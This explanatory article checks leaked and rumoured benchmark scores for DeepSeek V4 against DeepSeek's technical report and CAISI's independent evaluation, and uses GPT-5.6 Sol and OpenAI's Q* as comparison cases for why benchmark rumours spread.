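In January, The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek would launch V4 within weeks. Two people with direct knowledge of the plan said that V4 had beaten existing models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series at coding in internal benchmarks run by DeepSeek employees, but the report gave no scores. A follow-up article, *Insiders Say DeepSeek V4 Will Beat Claude and ChatGPT at Coding*, pointed out that nobody had published a benchmark result, so nobody could check the claim.

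Investors had reason to pay attention anyway. The launch of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 wiped about $600 billion off the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*. *DeepSeek V4*, a blog post by the coding-tools company Kilo Code, noted that by late February 2026 some news outlets were predicting that V4 would make US shares fall too.

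The 83.7% came from a screenshot on X, described in BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King*. The post put V4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 (80.9%) and GPT-5.2 (80.0%), and claimed running costs 20 to 40 times lower than OpenAI's. The image also showed 99.4% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and a score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of Epoch AI's research-level mathematics test.

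Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, replied that V4 had not taken that test, according to BestHub. BestHub, summarising someone else's article, reports that only OpenAI and the DeepSeek team had access to the problems, but Sevilla probably meant OpenAI and Epoch AI.

The 83.7% score continued to circulate after the denial. Kilo Code traced it to a deleted Reddit post and a tweet, and called it "plausible but unverified". On March 16, Gülen (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 and Tencent’s new Hunyuan model to launch in April*, attributed the same score to "internal leaks" but compared V4 with different models, writing that it might surpass "Claude 3.5 and GPT-5". Claude 3.5 dates from 2024, so surpassing it would hardly have been notable.

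Other rumours about V4 also circulated before the launch, and DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), makes it possible to check most of them:

| Rumour | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Launch around February 17, the Lunar New Year | April 24 |
| Can take in a million tokens at once | Correct |
| A new memory system called Engram | Not among the upgrades DeepSeek lists for V4 |
| Generates images and video as well as text | DeepSeek was still working on adding other media |
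| A price of about $0.27 per million tokens | $1.74 for new input to the larger version, V4 Pro |

The one correct detail did not require inside knowledge. BestHub notes that DeepSeek was already testing a model with a million-token context window in its own app when the screenshot circulated.

### Could the leaked numbers have been real?

Critics of the screenshot focused on its AIME score of 99.4%. They argued that this score is impossible because the two highest possible results are 119 out of 120 (99.2%) and 120 out of 120 (100%).

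A student's AIME mark is a whole number from 0 to 15, and the year's two papers have 30 problems between them. The total of 120 therefore assumes that the model took both papers four times. With a different number of runs, 99.4% is possible:

| Runs | Answers marked | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 119 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 180 | 179 | 99.4% |
| 16 | 480 | 477 | 99.4% |

DeepSeek generated 32 solutions to every problem for its test on Codeforces, a programming competition, so sixteen runs would not be unusual. The AIME objection therefore fails unless somebody knows how many runs there were.

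The same kind of arithmetic does not show that the coding score was forged. On 500 tasks, 83.7% is 418.5 tasks, which is impossible in a single run, but developers often average several runs. Opus 4.5's accepted record of 80.9% also gives a fraction, 404.5 tasks. The 83.7% score is just above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit of faulty tasks, but that is not evidence of forgery either, since later models scored far above that ceiling.

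Sevilla's denial is much stronger evidence. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems are private, so DeepSeek could not have produced a Tier 4 score by itself. Whoever made the image must have invented that score or taken it from somewhere else, so the image was not a genuine table of V4's results. This does not prove the 83.7% false, because SWE-bench Verified is public and DeepSeek could have run it, but the image was the only evidence for that figure.

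If the 83.7% score had been real, V4 would have beaten Opus 4.5's record by 2.8 points, or 14 tasks. At that level, each score on a 500-task test has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Even by the more generous rule of thumb for models tested on the same tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.4 points, so the score would not have shown that V4 was better at coding than Opus 4.5.

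The results after the launch don't settle whether the leaked figures were invented. DeepSeek's 80.6% is 3.1 points below the leaked score, and a change of scaffold can move a score by more than that. In LayerLens' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AIME 2026*, the released model scored 96.7%, or 29 of 30 problems. A model whose true accuracy was the leaked 99.4% would miss exactly one problem in about 15% of attempts at the full test. The AIME is too close to saturation to expose a false claim like this, because any leading model will score near the claimed figure.

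### What DeepSeek reported in April

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, in a large version called Pro and a cheaper one called Flash. Anyone could download both. *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model* (Muller, 2026) quotes the company as saying that only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat V4 Pro on tests of world knowledge, and only "slightly". This claim is fair for one test in DeepSeek's report, a set of factual questions in Chinese, where V4 scored 84.4% and Gemini 85.9%. On SimpleQA-Verified, a similar test in English, Gemini led by almost 18 points, with 75.6% to V4's 57.9%.

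On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek let the model run commands and edit files, with up to 500 steps per task. V4 scored 80.6%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and Kimi K2.6, a Chinese rival, scored 80.2%. The four models were within three tasks of each other, so none was clearly ahead. Trivium China wrote in *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026) that the release "landed flat" after very high expectations, and that V4 did not obviously beat even its best Chinese competitors.

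DeepSeek's report also allows a rough check of the January rumour. The company's engineers contributed about 200 tasks from their own work, and DeepSeek kept 30 of them as a private coding test:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 73% |

V4 clearly beat Sonnet 4.5 but not Opus 4.5, the best Claude model on sale in January. With 30 tasks, the 3-point gap to Opus is a single task, so the two models were about level. The claim that V4 "beats Claude" is too vague to be proved wrong, and The Information's sources may still have described what they saw accurately. They could have meant Sonnet, or an internal test that DeepSeek never published.

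DeepSeek also surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used V4 for coding. Just over half said it was ready to be their main coding model, and another 39% leaned towards yes. The original rumour was also based on employees' enthusiasm, which is weak evidence about how a model compares with rivals.

### The government's test

Because V4 was free to download, outsiders could test it without DeepSeek's help. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran it on rented computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and published the results on May 1:

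| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
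| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |

CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from a sample of the challenges. It concluded that V4 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 and lagged the leading US models by about 8 months.

CAISI scored V4 6.6 points lower on SWE-bench Verified than DeepSeek did. CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and limit on tokens. That tendency can't explain the whole gap, because Opus 4.6 scored only 1.8 points below the figure in DeepSeek's table. CAISI's general-purpose scaffold may have suited V4 less well than the one DeepSeek built, or V4 may have needed more tokens than CAISI allowed.

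### Turning nine scores into one number

To estimate the lag, CAISI needed a single measure of ability. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. Here the students are AI models. In the simplest version, which CAISI chose, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

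θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), which works out as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the gap in ability. CAISI stretches the scale so that every 200 points multiply the odds by 3. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so the ratio is

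3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are therefore about 12 times V4's. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

Twelve times the odds does not mean solving 12 times as many tasks:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

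The gap matters most on tasks that V4 usually fails. Both models nearly always succeed on easy tasks, so their scores on the mathematics tests are close.

This method assumes that a more able model has better odds on every task, but the results don't fit that assumption well. Opus 4.6 has 999 points, which should give it three times V4's odds on everything, yet V4 scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience. V4 was far behind on hacking, porting programs and abstract puzzles. The 8-month lag averages these results together, so it would mislead someone who only wanted a model for mathematics.

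DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was 3 to 6 months, but it was describing reasoning tests, on which V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For tasks that involve many steps and tools, it said only that V4 was slightly worse than the leading closed models. The available estimates therefore measure different things:

| Basis of the estimate | V4's lag |
|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of the scores DeepSeek published | About 2 months |
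| DeepSeek's statement about reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek's private coding test, where V4 was level with Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | About 8 months |

DeepSeek claimed less than its published scores supported. Its private coding test also suggests a longer lag than those scores do, but with only 30 tasks, this estimate is rough.

These figures are all for the April preview. DeepSeek replaced it on August 13, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). SemiAnalysis lists the new version at 62.7% on the programming test DeepSWE.

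### Can anyone check CAISI's result?

A sceptic could object that the US government found American models to be best on tests that only it can run. CAISI has not released PortBench, so nobody else can check it for faulty tasks or a set-up that favours one model. The audits of SWE-bench show how many errors a coding benchmark can contain even when its tasks are public.

CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them by their results. This matters because V4 and Opus 4.6 are about level on the five benchmarks that CAISI had described in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models. V4's deficit comes mostly from three of the other four: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas, so on the nine benchmarks in the table, those three would carry half of the total weight. If CAISI had added them after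 seeing V4's scores, the 8-month figure would mean little.

The commitment rules out picking favourable benchmarks, but it doesn't answer the whole objection, because a benchmark chosen in advance can still have faulty tasks or a scaffold that suits some models better. A dated public list of the benchmarks would make the commitment easier to verify. The commitment also covers the full set of benchmarks, not the selection in the chart that CAISI uses to contrast its results with DeepSeek's. That chart shows benchmarks on which V4 lags. The four on which V4 beat Opus 4.6 appear only in the full table, although DeepSeek's report had left them out too.

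Better support comes from the tests that CAISI doesn't control. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, close to its 16-point deficit on PortBench. The hacking challenges come from a platform that Arizona State University built. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so it probably didn't make a serious mistake in running the model. And it reported some results in V4's favour, such as a lower cost than GPT-5.4 mini, a US model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

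V4 probably lagged further behind on unfamiliar and multi-step tasks than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. The 8-month figure is less certain, because it depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

### A leak that was true

A leaked score can also be right. In July 2026, on the day OpenAI publicly launched GPT-5.6 Sol, a leak put the model's score on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of puzzle games, at 7.8%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gave the score as 7.78%, and ARC Prize confirmed it in its own analysis.

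The circumstances were very different from those of the V4 screenshot. OpenAI had already announced the model in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* and given a small group of partners access to it. The day before the launch, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that early reviewers were praising the model and that X users were debating what it could do. Readers had to wait only hours for an official figure. ARC Prize, an outside organisation, runs the private games itself and so could confirm or deny the score. Epoch AI could do the same for FrontierMath, and it denied the V4 figure.

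Even a true score needs explaining. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, calls the 7.8% score both scandalously bad and scandalously good. People find the games fairly easy, but GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% three months earlier, and the previous record was 1.5%. ARC Prize found that Sol almost always worked out the rules of a game but then failed to turn them into a plan. Alberto concluded that reaching 50% would depend on better scaffolding rather than a smarter model. Within three weeks, OpenAI nearly tripled the same model's score on the public games by changing two settings.

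### Why rumours come with scores

Some rumours about models include no numbers. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the company's board about a discovery, which some staff connected with a project called Q*. The main evidence was that the model could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The report did not include a benchmark name or a score.

GPT-4 had already scored 92% on GSM8K, so school arithmetic was not a new ability by then. Q* could have been important only if it solved the problems in a new way, and the public could not tell whether it did. Still, the Q* story, though vague, was closer to the truth than the detailed V4 one, because there was a real project behind it. Reuters reported the following year that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry, the code name that the press later used for the reasoning model o1.

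Scores probably suit rumours for several reasons, though this is an inference from these cases, not a study's finding. A score fits in a headline or screenshot, and a decimal place makes it look measured. Readers who know the current record can rank the new model without understanding the test. Hardly anyone can show that the score is wrong until the developer releases the model. A claim that a model "handles long programs well" is just as hard to check, but it gives people much less to repeat.

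A plausible score is also easy to invent. In February 2026 the best models all scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, so anyone could have guessed that the next one would score a little more. The invented 83.7% was only 3.1 points from DeepSeek's own figure, but that is not evidence that its source had inside knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8% would have been much harder to guess, because it was five times the previous record.
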